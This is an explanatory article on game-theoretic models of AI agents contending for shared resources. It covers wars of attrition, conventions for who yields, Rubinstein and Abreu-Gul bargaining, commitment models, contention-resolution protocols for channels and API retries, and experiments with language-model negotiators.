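The best-known convention, which biologists call the bourgeois strategy, is that the holder keeps the resource until it has finished. If both agents follow it, neither can gain by being the only one to deviate. A newcomer that challenges the holder takes losses in a standoff it can't win, and a holder that gives way loses the resource for nothing. In the earlier Chicken game, where the GPU was worth $10, an agent that was the holder half the time would average $5 a contest, compared with $3.33 when both agents choose at random.

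The opposite rule, under which a newcomer always displaces the holder, passes the same test. But there may be a practical reason to favour the holder if it is more likely to get stuck. Suppose the GPU is worth $60 to both agents, the holder has a 1% chance of hanging before it lets go, and a newcomer's request has a 0.1% chance of getting stuck. By the calculation used above for unequal values, the newcomer yields at once 90% of the time. If newcomers were more likely to get stuck, holders would yield instead.

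Some labels are better than others for deciding who yields. Agent numbers never tie, but if the lower number always wins, the same agent always loses. Arrival order spreads the wins more evenly, but the agents need a common record of who came first, and two requests may reach different machines in different orders. Possession is easy to check if the resource has a lock. Seniority may tie, and because it is also evidence of how much a job is worth, it affects beliefs about strength as well as serving as a label.

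A convention works reliably only if both agents follow it. Suppose A follows "the holder keeps it" and B follows "the agent with the more senior user goes first". If A holds the GPU and B has the more senior user, each expects the other to yield, and neither does. If B holds the GPU and A has the more senior user, both yield. The mismatch causes no trouble when the holder also has the more senior user, so it could go unnoticed for a long time.

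If possession and seniority are unrelated, the two rules favor the same agent in half of all contests, both agents hold in a quarter, and both yield in a quarter. With the payoffs from the Chicken game, each agent averages $1.25, less than if they had no convention and chose at random. In a contest without a time limit, two agents that both held and never doubted their own rule would wait indefinitely. An agent could limit its losses by treating unexpected resistance as evidence that its rival follows a different rule. But if both agents draw that conclusion at the same time, they will both yield.

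A visible difference does not automatically become a convention for who yields, at least among people. In the experiments in *Upper-body Strength and Conflict Resolution in Human Males*, men competed for money in an anonymous war of attrition, in which physical strength gave no advantage. Some of them saw a silhouette of their opponent's body. Three initial studies gave some support to the idea that men defer to a stronger opponent, but strength made little difference overall, according to PsyPost's *Being big and strong counts for little in non-physical conflicts*.

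### Robots in a narrow passage

Robotics researchers tested such rules long before language-model agents existed. In 2000, Richard Vaughan and colleagues simulated robots that carried goods around a building without central control and often blocked each other in doorways and corridors. They modelled their solution on animals that settle disputes by display instead of fighting. When two robots met, each chose an aggression level and backed away until the other was far enough off. A more aggressive robot required less distance, so it stopped retreating first and drove forward, forcing the other to retreat until there was room to pass. The robots needed only the sensors they already used to steer, with no radio link or identity numbers.

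*Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005), a thesis that Vaughan supervised, reports that the robots completed more trips with these contests than without them. The number of trips did not differ measurably whether a robot chose its level at random, took it from a fixed hierarchy or based it on the free space around it. Breaking the symmetry between the robots was enough, as it would be with a label that doesn't affect payoffs.

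Zuluaga looked for a rule that would work better than choosing the winner at random. He first favored the robot that had spent longer on its current trip. Time already spent doesn't matter in itself, but it was a rough guide to how much ground the robot would have to cover again if it backed up. His second rule counted only time spent inside the narrow passage, which is a better guide to that distance. The table gives the average number of trips by a team of six simulated robots. Trials lasted half an hour in the first building and an hour in the first run in the second building. Zuluaga ran the later trials on a different computer, which changed the robots' timing, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

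| Building and run | No contest | Random level | Time on whole trip | Time in passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridors, first run | 28.0 | 87.3 | 79.5 | – |
| Long corridors, first run | 25.1 | 65.5 | 112.9 | – |
| Short corridors, later run | – | 65.5 | 63.6 | 75.3 |
| Long corridors, later run | – | 64.2 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

The gain over "no contest" was large partly because a blocked robot in that condition wandered at random until its way was clear. The choice of winner mattered most in long corridors, where the wrong result forced a robot to reverse a long way. In the first building, the narrow stretch lay halfway between the two destinations. Robots that met there had often been travelling for about the same time, so their levels were similar and their contests took a long time.

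Zuluaga then tried the method on two real robots driving in opposite directions around a small loop. There was too little room for long retreats, so he replaced them with what he called a "staring contest". Both robots stopped, and each converted its aggression level into a time it would wait before backing up. This has the form of a war of attrition, except that both robots ran the same program for the benefit of the team, and neither could gain by exaggerating its claim. In simulation, robots using the rule based on time in the passage did 41.7 units of work, compared with 34.4 for robots with random aggression levels. The rule also did better on the real robots, though Zuluaga ran only three twenty-minute trials of each method.

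Zhang and Vaughan later extended the method to dynamic teams and reported the best performance up to that time. In *Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation*, Mitra and Shell examined whether the display was worth the time it took. Their two robots had few sensors and contested a passage by bumping, backing up and trying again. When the robots met near the middle of a long passage, their claims were almost equal, and the display took so long that a fixed priority order worked better. Near either end, the display was short, and the robot with more to lose by yielding usually won.

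A robot could also shorten a losing contest by watching whether it was gaining or losing ground. After a single observation, it correctly predicted the result of the full contest about 90% of the time.

The fixed order had its own serious drawback. In Mitra and Shell's simulations, some combinations of route lengths made the lower-ranked robot meet the other every time it entered the passage. It made no progress while the higher-ranked robot completed more than fifteen laps.

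## Bargaining over a share while delay is costly

The GPU in the earlier examples went to one agent or the other, but agents can often divide a resource. Suppose A and B must share a block of 100 GPU-hours on a cluster, and each hour is worth $1 to either of them. Neither can start work until they agree on how much each one gets, and both still lose something while they argue.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, worked out what happens if two such bargainers take turns proposing a split. The one who receives a proposal either accepts it or rejects it and makes its own in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds.

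### How patience sets the split

A discount factor measures an agent's patience. It is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after one more round of delay. Suppose A's factor, d1, is 0.9, and B's factor, d2, is only 0.8 because B's user has a nearer deadline. Each rejected offer reduces the value of A's eventual payoff by 10% and B's by 20%.

Let x be the share A keeps when A proposes, and y the share B keeps when B proposes. A has no reason to offer B more than B could get by refusing. If B refuses, it keeps y one round later, which is worth d2 × y now. So A offers exactly that, and 1 − x = d2 × y. By the same reasoning, B offers A exactly d1 × x, and 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the two equations gives

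x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2)

which is 0.2/0.28, or 0.71. A proposes to keep 71.4 hours, and B accepts the other 28.6 at once. If B proposes first, it keeps 35.7 hours and A gets 64.3. Rubinstein proved that no other split is consistent with subgame perfection. The war of attrition has a continuum of equilibria, many of them wasteful, whereas here the mere possibility of delay determines the split and no delay occurs.

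The first proposer has an advantage because the other agent must wait a round to make a counter-offer. Two agents with the same factor of 0.9 split the block 52.6 to 47.4. The advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter. If A and B kept losing value at their existing rates per minute but could exchange many offers a minute, A would get about 68 hours whichever agent proposed first.

Relative speed of reply still matters even when both agents are fast. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, point out that the split in Rubinstein's model depends on the ratio between the two agents' delays after rejecting an offer. Suppose A and B are equally impatient, but A takes one second to send B a counter-offer, while B, which reasons at length before each message, takes nine. By their formula, A gets 90% of the block, even though the exchange takes seconds and neither agent loses much from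 the delay.

A known last round also changes the result. Whoever proposes in that round can take everything, and the earlier offers follow by backward induction. With the original discount factors, A keeps all 100 hours if there is only one round, 20 if there are two, 92 if there are three and 34 if there are four. These swings shrink slowly as rounds are added. With 20 rounds, A keeps 69 hours, close to the 71 it would keep with no limit.

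### A fixed cost per round

Rubinstein also solved the game for agents that each pay a fixed amount per round of delay, whatever share they end up with. Say A spends 50 cents a round on tokens, B spends 51, and neither discounts. If A proposes first, it gets all 100 hours. If B proposes first, B keeps half an hour, which is worth the 50 cents A saves by accepting now. If the two costs are equal, many splits are possible.

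A difference of one cent in what waiting costs them is enough to decide the whole block. Starting from any split in the middle, B will accept an offer that leaves it 51 cents worse off than its own next proposal would, and A will accept one that leaves it 50 cents worse off than its own. Each pair of rounds the agents look ahead therefore moves the split one cent towards A. Because the talks have no last round, the cents add up until B has nothing left to give.

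Under discounting, the same process stops partway, because an agent loses less from delay as its share shrinks. With a 10% discount, an agent that expects ten hours loses one, while a rival that expects ninety loses nine. A slight difference in patience therefore has only a slight effect on the split. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, the more patient agent gets 55 of the 100 hours when it proposes first.

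Both forms of cost apply to AI agents. Tokens and server calls are a fixed cost, since they cost the same whatever the agent gets. Discounting better describes cases where the work loses value with time or the reserved block runs down during the talks. It also describes an agent that doesn't mind waiting but expects one round in ten to end in a crash that leaves both sides with nothing.

When agents both discount and pay message fees, the split depends on the relative size of the two. Suppose A and B each discount by 1% a round, and B also pays 3 cents more than A for each message. On a block worth $100, a round of delay loses up to $1 of value, and A gets about 52 hours if it proposes first. On a block worth $2, the loss is at most 2 cents, which is less than the difference in fees, and A takes everything. Extreme splits are therefore most likely in small disputes, where message fees are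 large relative to the value of the resource.

### Stubborn types and the return of waiting

Rubinstein's bargainers know that both of them would rather compromise than wait. Abreu and Gul asked what happens if either might be a stubborn type, which always demands a certain share, accepts that much or more, and refuses anything less. A user can create such an agent just by writing "never accept less than 70 hours" into its instructions.

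Suppose each agent has demanded 70 hours, and A, which is flexible, considers offering a compromise. A stubborn agent would never do this, so the offer would reveal that A is flexible, while A would still not know whether B is. B could then keep acting stubborn. Abreu and Gul, extending an argument by the game theorist Roger Myerson, show that A would have to accept B's demand almost immediately if offers are frequent. Offering a compromise is therefore worth no more to A than yielding outright, and the same is true for B. Each can only yield or wait, as in a war of attrition.

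The earlier rule, a yield rate of c/V, still applies. An agent that yields gets 30 hours and one that wins gets 70, so V is 40 hours. If delay shrinks every payoff by 2% a minute, an agent that waits loses 2% of the 30 hours it could have had by yielding, so c is 0.6 hours a minute. The overall yield rate is 0.6/40, or 1.5% a minute. In general, if agent i demands share a, agent j demands share b, and j's payoffs shrink at rate r, then i yields at rate r(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

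Stubborn agents never yield, so the longer an agent stays, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If that chance starts at z, and its opponent expects it to yield at rate λ per minute, the chance grows to z × e^(λt) after t minutes and reaches 1 after ln(1/z)/λ minutes. As with Myatt's agents that might hang, the chances for both agents must reach 1 at the same moment.

This condition determines who yields at the start. Suppose there is a 10% chance that A is stubborn and a 1% chance that B is. At a yield rate of 1.5% a minute, A's reputation for stubbornness would reach certainty after 154 minutes and B's after 307. B can catch up only by yielding at the start with probability 0.9. If it doesn't yield then, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1, or 10%, the same as A's. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006) gives the general formula for the probability of yielding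 at the start as 1 − z₂ × z₁^(−λ₂/λ₁) when agent 2 is the weaker one. Both reputations then grow to 25% after an hour and 60% after two. A flexible A can expect 66 hours and a flexible B only 30.

Unlike Myatt's agents, these two also choose their demands, and demanding more weakens an agent's position. Suppose A demands 80 hours and B demands 70, and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn. Yielding would now get B only 20 hours, so B loses little by waiting, and A has to yield more slowly to keep B indifferent. A's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows more slowly, and A yields at the outset with probability 0.78.

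Equally matched agents do worst. If both demand 70 hours and each has a 1% chance of being stubborn, neither yields at the start. A flexible agent expects the same 30 hours it would get by yielding at once, so the two together lose at least 40 of the 100 hours to delay. They still agree eventually unless both are stubborn, which happens once in 10,000 contests.

Abreu and Gul prove that this waste disappears as stubborn types become very rare, provided that those types might make a wide range of demands. Flexible agents then get shares inversely proportional to the rates at which they lose value. With the discount factors from the first example, A gets 68 hours, the same as in Rubinstein's game with very rapid offers. But the speed of reply no longer affects the shares, so the agent that answered in one second instead of nine would get half the block. Its rival's decision now depends on whether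 a better offer will ever come, not on the time between offers.

That result may not hold if an agent that demands 70 hours would secretly settle for somewhat less, because who can offer what, and when, may then matter again. The order in which the agents first state their demands can also matter. People seem to see the value of a reputation for stubbornness. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer added stubborn bargainers to a laboratory version of the game, and the human subjects imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

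### Commitments and visible policies

In Abreu and Gul's model, an agent can show that it is stubborn only by waiting. A software agent may have faster ways, such as giving the other side its code or a copy of its instructions that a third party has checked. If stubborn agents could prove that they were stubborn, the other side could infer that any agent without proof was flexible, and waiting would serve no purpose. Two flexible agents could settle at once on Rubinstein's split. But a flexible agent would then have a motive to make itself stubborn and prove it before its rival did.

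*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a general model of agents with such powers. Each agent eventually commits to a program, a fixed procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. Before that, it can make partial commitments, for example by ruling out any share below half or by handing later decisions to a successor that it has trained to bargain in a certain way. It can also open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments, or spend time preparing. Bargaining itself starts when each agent knows the other's program. If their demands are compatible, they split the resource. Otherwise each takes its outside option, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict.

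Programs can respond to each other, so an agent does not have to choose between a rigid demand and giving in. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other program will eventually give in, and otherwise insists on half.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. The model covers only two agents at a time, so neither has to consider how others will treat it later. It also leaves out the choices of the humans who build the agents. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents maximise expected utility, have fixed abilities, commit simultaneously and all at once, or have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments.

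Without accurate beliefs, the agents need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Suppose A and B can each commit to demanding 70 hours or to a modest program that will accept 30. Two modest programs split the block equally, and two demands of 70 leave both agents with nothing. This is again a game of Chicken, and in its mixed equilibrium each agent commits to 70 with probability 0.4, so their demands clash 16% of the time. Now suppose each agent thinks the other has only a 20% chance of demanding 70. Each then expects an average of 56 hours from demanding 70 and 46 from the modest program, so both demand 70 and lose the whole block. In a war of attrition, an agent that had misjudged its rival could still yield, but here both agents discover their mistake only after they have committed.

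More information does not always prevent this. If B expects A to see a commitment and adapt to it, B has a reason to commit early to a high demand. A might therefore close its channel to show B that committing early would not influence A. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because B might do the same. The two agents could then lock in incompatible demands because each had tried to keep the other from pressuring it.

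A conditional clause in each agent's program could help. Each agent might demand 70 hours but agree to split the block equally if the demands clash and the other's program contains the same clause. DiGiovanni lists this kind of renegotiation layer among capabilities AIs might develop. The clause protects agents only if both have it, and A and B might also disagree about the fallback split.

The model is qualitative. It includes no loss per unit of time before the commitments and no estimate of how often demands would clash, so it gives reasons for concern but no forecast. It also assumes that commitments are fully credible, which is a strong assumption because a language model's instructions are only partial evidence of what it will do.

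### Language models that bargain against the clock

Several recent experiments test whether language models bargain as Rubinstein's theory predicts. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which one model as buyer and another as seller alternated offers on the quantity and price of a shipment. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, the prompt gave each agent both sides' discount factors and a limit of ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low, which gives even ideal bargainers some reason to delay. The theoretical benchmark is an average of 1.25 rounds.

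In that experiment the models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average. Before discounting, their deals captured 95.4% of the greatest possible gain. After discounting, they captured 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. The most capable models made better deals than the weakest but took longer (3.25 rounds against 2.75), and the two groups did equally well after discounting.

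Patience affected the split in the predicted direction, but less than predicted. Results from the GLEE competition, a tournament of bargaining programs, show a similar pattern. The competition uses the benchmark from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), which includes a version of Rubinstein's game. In *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, Srivastava and Aglan (2026) entered a program that followed fixed rules and did not call a language model. It played against humans, language-model agents and the organisers' own programs. From its opponents' replies, they estimated the smallest share an artificial opponent would accept. The table compares both sets of results with theory. The theoretical figures in the last two rows use Rubinstein's formula for bargaining with no limit on rounds, though these games had a known last round.

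| Measure | Discount factors | Theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's share, Liang and Xu | Buyer 0.4, seller 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| Buyer's share, Liang and Xu | Buyer 0.9, seller 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| Smallest share accepted, Srivastava and Aglan | Responder 0.8, proposer 0.95 | 17% | 28% |
| Smallest share accepted, Srivastava and Aglan | Responder 1.0, proposer 0.95 | 100% | 51–52% |

In both studies, the bargainers stayed closer to an even split than the theory predicts. Of the factors that Liang and Xu varied, patience had the most influence on the split, but it explained only about 14% of the total variation. Moving first hardly mattered. Buyers got 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they made the second, whereas Rubinstein's formula gives an average difference of about eight points for the experiment's discount factors.

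An agent that plays the equilibrium against such opponents does badly. Srivastava and Aglan replayed thousands of their program's games with different rules, scoring each result by its rank among other players' results in the same situation. In replays where the recorded games determined every move by the opponent, pure equilibrium play ranked about five to eight percentile points lower than their final program, which adjusted its demands to what other players usually got. A program that insisted on even splits did about as badly. An early version of their program had followed the theory by opening with a request for less than half whenever the opponent would have the last offer, though opponents often accepted an even split. For the replays, the researchers had to assume that opponents would not have reacted to the changed strategy. In the one case they could check against live play, the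 effect in the replay was roughly twice as large.

The discount factors in these experiments are numbers in a prompt or a scoring rule, and a round may take only seconds. Liang and Xu therefore distinguish the discount factor a user writes in the prompt from the true one, which reflects how much delay reduces that user's payoff. In Rubinstein's model, an agent that appears more patient gets a larger share, so users would have reason to exaggerate their patience. The experiment supports this only in part. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned most as sellers if the prompt said 0.9. But when the true factor was 0.9, five of the nine earned more as buyers if the prompt understated it. The prompted factor clearly affected earnings, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results.

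None of these experiments planted stubborn agents among flexible ones, so they don't test Abreu and Gul's theory. Srivastava and Aglan found that, among opponents that both accepted and rejected offers in a game, 93% behaved as if they had one fixed minimum throughout. That resembles stubbornness, but an agent that answers only two or three offers can easily fit the pattern by chance. Older work suggests that agents can learn to use threats. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained neural networks by trial and error to bargain with discount factors and a deadline. Against opponents that responded to their behaviour, the networks sometimes obtained fairer splits through threats that a rational agent would not carry out.

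Agents can also have trouble with deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four to six minutes. Delay carried no penalty until time ran out, when the agents lost the deal. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached agreement in only 4% of negotiations when told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the time left. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a clock, they agreed in 98% to 100%, so they could negotiate but handled time badly.

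The clock raised the share of offers the agents accepted from 0.6% to 4.5%, but made little difference to what they offered. A reminder to act with urgency, with no figure for the time left, worked even better. Telling the agents to keep track of time themselves raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's agreement rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, but GPT-5-mini did slightly worse. Reasoning also used up negotiating time. Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B model reached agreement in 31% of negotiations with reasoning switched off and in none with it on, because it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message.

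An agent that has lost track of time can look like a stubborn one. In Abreu and Gul's theory, an agent that keeps refusing is either stubborn or knowingly accepting the losses from delay in order to seem stubborn. The agents that Sehgal and colleagues tested often fit neither description, and a rival that yielded to them would have misread why they persisted.

Many other bargaining experiments have no penalty for delay. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips over nine fixed turns, and each player's payoff was the gain in value of its chips. A rejected offer used up a turn, but delay didn't reduce the value of a later trade. OpenAI's GPT-4o made cautious offers that other copies of it usually accepted, while people made offers that looked fairer and were refused more often. These results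 don't show how either would bargain if each refusal lowered their payoff.

*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) limited the number of turns but likewise used no discounting. When copies of one model haggled over a price, the first offer strongly predicted the final one, with a correlation of about 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GLEE's price-haggling game also has no cost per round, as *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) notes. Of GLEE's games, only the bargaining game is therefore relevant to how agents weigh a larger share against a quicker deal.

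## Many agents on one channel or queue

In the contests so far, two agents wanted a resource, and the loser went without or took a smaller share. Often, though, many agents need the same resource for only a moment each, and those that fail to get it try again. The standard model, which comes from computer networks, divides time into equal slots and gives each agent one message to send over a shared channel. A message gets through only if no other agent transmits in the same slot. Otherwise the messages collide and all of them fail. An agent that succeeds leaves, and the rest continue. Each agent wants to minimise its own expected delay, counted in slots up to and including the one in which it succeeds.

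### Two agents

Suppose A and B each have a message to send, and both can detect whether the last slot was empty, successful or a collision. Until one succeeds, each transmits with probability p in each slot. Let F be the average number of slots A still needs.

If A transmits, it uses one slot, and with probability p it collides with B and has to start over, so its average delay is 1 + pF. If A stays quiet, it also uses one slot. With probability p, B gets through and A needs one more slot. Otherwise, A has to start over. A's average delay from staying quiet is therefore 1 + p + (1 − p)F.

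In equilibrium, both expressions equal F. Setting F = 1 + pF gives F = 1/(1 − p), and substituting this into F = 1 + p + (1 − p)F gives p² + p = 1. So p = (√5 − 1)/2 = 0.618. Nadav derives the same value in a thesis on network protocols for selfish users. Each agent waits 2.62 slots on average.

If the agents could agree on a common probability, they would choose 0.5, which lowers the average delay to 2.5 slots. But that is not an equilibrium, because if B transmits half the time, A can transmit in every slot and get through in 2 slots on average, while B needs 3. Taking turns lowers the average delay to 1.5 slots, since one agent needs 1 slot and the other needs 2. So selfishness adds only about a tenth of a slot to each agent's average delay, while the lack of a rule for who goes first adds a full slot.

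As in Chicken, there are also equilibria in which the two agents act differently. If A transmits in every slot, B's best response is to let A through, which delays B by only one slot.

### Why selfishness costs more in larger groups

Solving Nadav's equations for larger groups gives the figures below. The probability applies while all k agents are still waiting, and delays are in slots.

| Agents (k) | Equilibrium chance of transmitting | Average delay in equilibrium | Average delay if each transmits with probability 1/k | Average delay if they take turns |
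|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.618 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.444 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.341 | 43 | 13.5 | 5.5 |

Nadav treats transmitting with probability 1/k, where k is the number of agents still waiting, as the best that identical agents can do if they ignore the channel's history. Selfish agents, however, have a reason to transmit more often. Suppose ten agents each transmit with probability 1/10. An agent that transmits gets through with probability 0.387. If it stays quiet, the chance that one of the other nine gets through is also 0.387. But getting through ends the agent's wait, while a rival's departure only shortens it, so every agent would rather transmit. An agent that transmitted in every slot while the others kept to 1/10 would cut its average delay from 13.5 slots to 2.6.

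Nadav proves that the equilibrium probability shrinks only with the square root of the number of agents, and that average delay grows exponentially with that square root. For 100 agents, a curve that closely fits the probabilities Nadav computed implies a delay of hundreds of thousands of slots, compared with about 136 at a probability of 1/k.

The result depends partly on how the cost of delay changes over time. If each additional slot costs less than the one before, the equilibrium delay still grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each costs more, the delay grows only linearly, but an equilibrium may not exist.

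With three or more agents, there is an even worse equilibrium, in which all of them transmit in every slot. No agent ever gets through, and one that stops transmitting gains nothing, because the others still collide.

### The threat of a jammed channel

Fiat, Mansour and Nadav used this bad equilibrium as a threat. Their protocol sets a deadline after a number of slots proportional to the number of agents. Agents still waiting then transmit continuously for a period that grows exponentially with the size of the group, before returning to the ordinary equilibrium. Unlike the threat from the agent with a known token budget, this one is credible, and it works without an outside enforcer, because no agent gains by being the only one to stop transmitting.

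With a deadline, agents mainly care about getting through in time. Each rival that leaves greatly reduces the risk of failure for those that remain, so letting another agent go first is almost as good as going first. Nadav proves that if n agents have at least 15n slots before the deadline, all of them almost always finish in time.

A tight deadline has the opposite effect. With about 2n slots left, the agents transmit almost constantly and practically none gets through. In Nadav's numerical solution for 20 agents and a deadline at slot 100, while all 20 are still waiting, each transmits with a probability close to 1/20 until about slot 30. The probability then quickly rises to 1.

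The scheme assumes that attempts are free. Christodoulou, Ligett and Pyrga write in *Contention Resolution under Selfishness* that it "completely collapses" if each transmission has a cost. An agent then has no reason to make an attempt that is certain to collide, so jamming the channel is no longer an equilibrium. This matters for AI agents because an attempt often requires a model call.

### Backoff in networks and API retries

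Ordinary networks rely on users to follow the rules. In Norman Abramson's ALOHA protocol, a user whose message collides with another waits a random time and tries again. This is the simplest form of backoff. Ethernet uses exponential backoff, in which a device doubles the range of its random waits after each collision. Many programs retry failed requests to web services in the same way, and engineers call the random part of the wait "jitter".

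Much of the channel's capacity goes to waste even when every agent follows the rules. Under standard assumptions, slotted ALOHA delivers a message in at most 37% of slots. In a more elaborate method, the agents involved in a collision toss coins to decide which of them try again first, while all the others stay quiet. One version of this method reaches about 49%. Nadav points out that, with either method, an agent that cheats at the random step can get through much sooner.

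Unlike the channel, an API can usually serve several requests at once and rejects only the excess. An agent that retries without pause therefore takes places from other agents rather than blocking everyone. The incentive is similar, though, because an agent benefits from retrying immediately if the others back off.

An API client also typically learns less than the agents in Nadav's model, since it finds out whether the service is busy only by trying. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Contention Resolution with Limited Feedback*, study agents that learn only the results of their own attempts. For two agents, they find an equilibrium in which each transmits with probability 2/3 in the first slot and after every collision, and always transmits after a slot in which it did not transmit. The average delay is 3 slots, compared with 2.62 when both agents learn what happened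 in every slot.

They also prove that no backoff protocol with a finite expected delay is an equilibrium, even for two agents. They define a backoff protocol as one in which an agent's chance of transmitting depends only on how many times it has failed. In an equilibrium, every course of action that the protocol might produce must have the same expected delay, or the agent would avoid the worse ones. An agent that has never collided transmits with the same probability in each slot, so it might by chance stay quiet for any number of slots. The expected delay would have to exceed that number, however large, so it cannot be finite. A similar result rules out protocols in which the chance of transmitting depends only on the time.

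Backoff therefore works because software makers build it in and few users change it, but an agent that writes its own retry code can easily do so.

### What an infinite expected delay means

For three or more agents with the same limited feedback, Christodoulou and his co-authors give a protocol that is an equilibrium and usually fast. Each agent transmits with a low probability, which it raises over time as it estimates how many others remain. After a deadline, it transmits in every slot. For n agents, the deadline can be as early as about 3.7n slots, and the probability that all of them finish by then approaches 1 as n grows.

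Yet the expected delay is infinite, because there is a tiny chance that several agents are still waiting at the deadline and then block each other permanently. If one run in a million never finished, the average delay would be infinite even if all the others finished within 40 slots.

The infinite average also makes the protocol an equilibrium. Whatever a single agent does, some chance of a permanent jam remains, so its expected delay stays infinite. This equilibrium is weak, because an agent that transmitted constantly from the start would usually get through much sooner than the others, even though its average delay would still be infinite. An agent that cared about its typical delay, or would give up after an hour, would have reason to cheat. In the protocol of Fiat and his co-authors, the jam eventually ends and expected delays are finite, so obeying the rule is better than cheating.

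A year later, members of the same group showed in *A 3-player protocol preventing persistence in strategic contention with limited feedback* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2017) that a protocol with limited feedback can deter constant transmission without making the expected delay infinite for agents that follow it. Three agents transmit in every slot except certain special ones, where each stays quiet with probability 1/4. The gaps between special slots grow by about 10% each time. An agent that always transmits gets through only if both others are quiet in the same special slot, which happens one time in sixteen. The gaps grow faster than its chance of still being stuck falls, so its expected delay is infinite. If all three follow the protocol, one of them gets through in about 14% of the special slots, which is often enough to keep the expected delay finite. But the proven upper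 limit on that delay is 2,759 slots, whereas three agents taking turns would average 2. The protocol also deters only agents that at some point begin to transmit constantly, and other ways of cheating may still shorten an agent's delay.

### Several channels

A second channel helps small groups a lot. Christodoulou, Melissourgos and Spirakis (2018), in *Strategic Contention Resolution in Multiple Channels*, consider agents that transmit in every slot on a channel they pick at random. With two channels, this strategy is an equilibrium for up to four agents. The average delay is 2 slots for two agents, 2.67 for three and 4 for four. With five agents, one of them would do better to sit out the first slot. With three channels, the strategy is an equilibrium for up to five agents, and the average delay for five is about 3 slots.

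Large groups face long delays on two channels, as they do on one. Even when each agent always knows how many others remain, the equilibrium delay grows exponentially with the square root of the group's size.

The jamming threat is also harder to make, because blocking everyone requires at least two agents to transmit on every channel. Identical agents can spread across channels only by choosing at random, and there is always some chance that they have all made the same choices so far. They would then all pick the same channel next and leave another free. The 2018 paper proves that, with two or more channels, no equilibrium protocol for identical agents can have both a finite expected delay and a slot in which nobody can get through.

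Christodoulou and his co-authors therefore accept an infinite expected delay in exchange for a typical finishing time proportional to the number of agents divided by the number of channels. They argue that a finite but exponential delay is no better in practice, since waiting e¹⁰ milliseconds, about 22 seconds, is like waiting forever in real-time communication. It is still unknown whether a fast equilibrium with a finite expected delay exists for several channels.

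### More contenders than prizes

Agents that fail to get a channel can try again, but agents that contend for a few GPUs may have to go without. *The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) extends the war of attrition to N + K contenders for N prizes. Each contender knows only how much it values a prize itself, and the contest ends once K of them have given up. The result depends on whether a contender's costs stop when it leaves.

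When N + K agents contend for N prizes and an agent's waiting costs stop once it leaves, the K − 1 agents with the lowest values leave at once, and only N + 1 keep waiting. While more than one agent must still leave, the one closest to giving up would have to outlast more than one rival that values the prize more, so it leaves immediately to avoid the cost of waiting. The same reasoning applies to the next agent, until only one more has to leave. Strictly, Klemperer and Bulow derive this result as the limit when the costs that continue after leaving shrink to zero.

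Suppose five agents want one GPU, their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $60, and each minute of waiting costs an agent $1. Three leave immediately. The other two wait 20 minutes on average and spend a total of $40, for a GPU worth an average of $50 to the winner. In the earlier contest between two such agents, they spent an average total of $20 for a GPU worth an average of $40 to the winner. Extra contenders raise the cost even though they leave immediately, because the two that stay have higher values on average.

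Costs may instead continue for everyone until the contest ends. In Klemperer and Bulow's example, firms lose money until their industry settles on a standard, even after giving up on their own proposals. Coding agents would be in the same position if none could start until all had accepted one file format. Leaving then saves an agent nothing unless its departure is the last one needed, so it can choose when to leave as if its departure will be the last. Klemperer and Bulow find that this time depends neither on K nor on what the others do.

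With five agents and one prize, an agent with a value of $30 would therefore hold out for 11.6 minutes, the same as against a single rival. The contest would last 37 minutes on average and cost the five agents $185 in total, for a prize worth $50 to the winner. Klemperer and Bulow also use the model to explain how long it takes to assemble a winning coalition for a bill in politics.

### Nine language-model agents and two servers

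Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested how language-model agents share limited capacity in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. They gave each agent one job and told it to finish that job before a deadline. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. If too many agents chose a server, a lottery decided which jobs it accepted.

In the main test, nine agents had one round left, and each chose A, B or waiting without seeing the others' choices. A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A's capacity as zero. All nine agents also received a correct record of a successful request to A.

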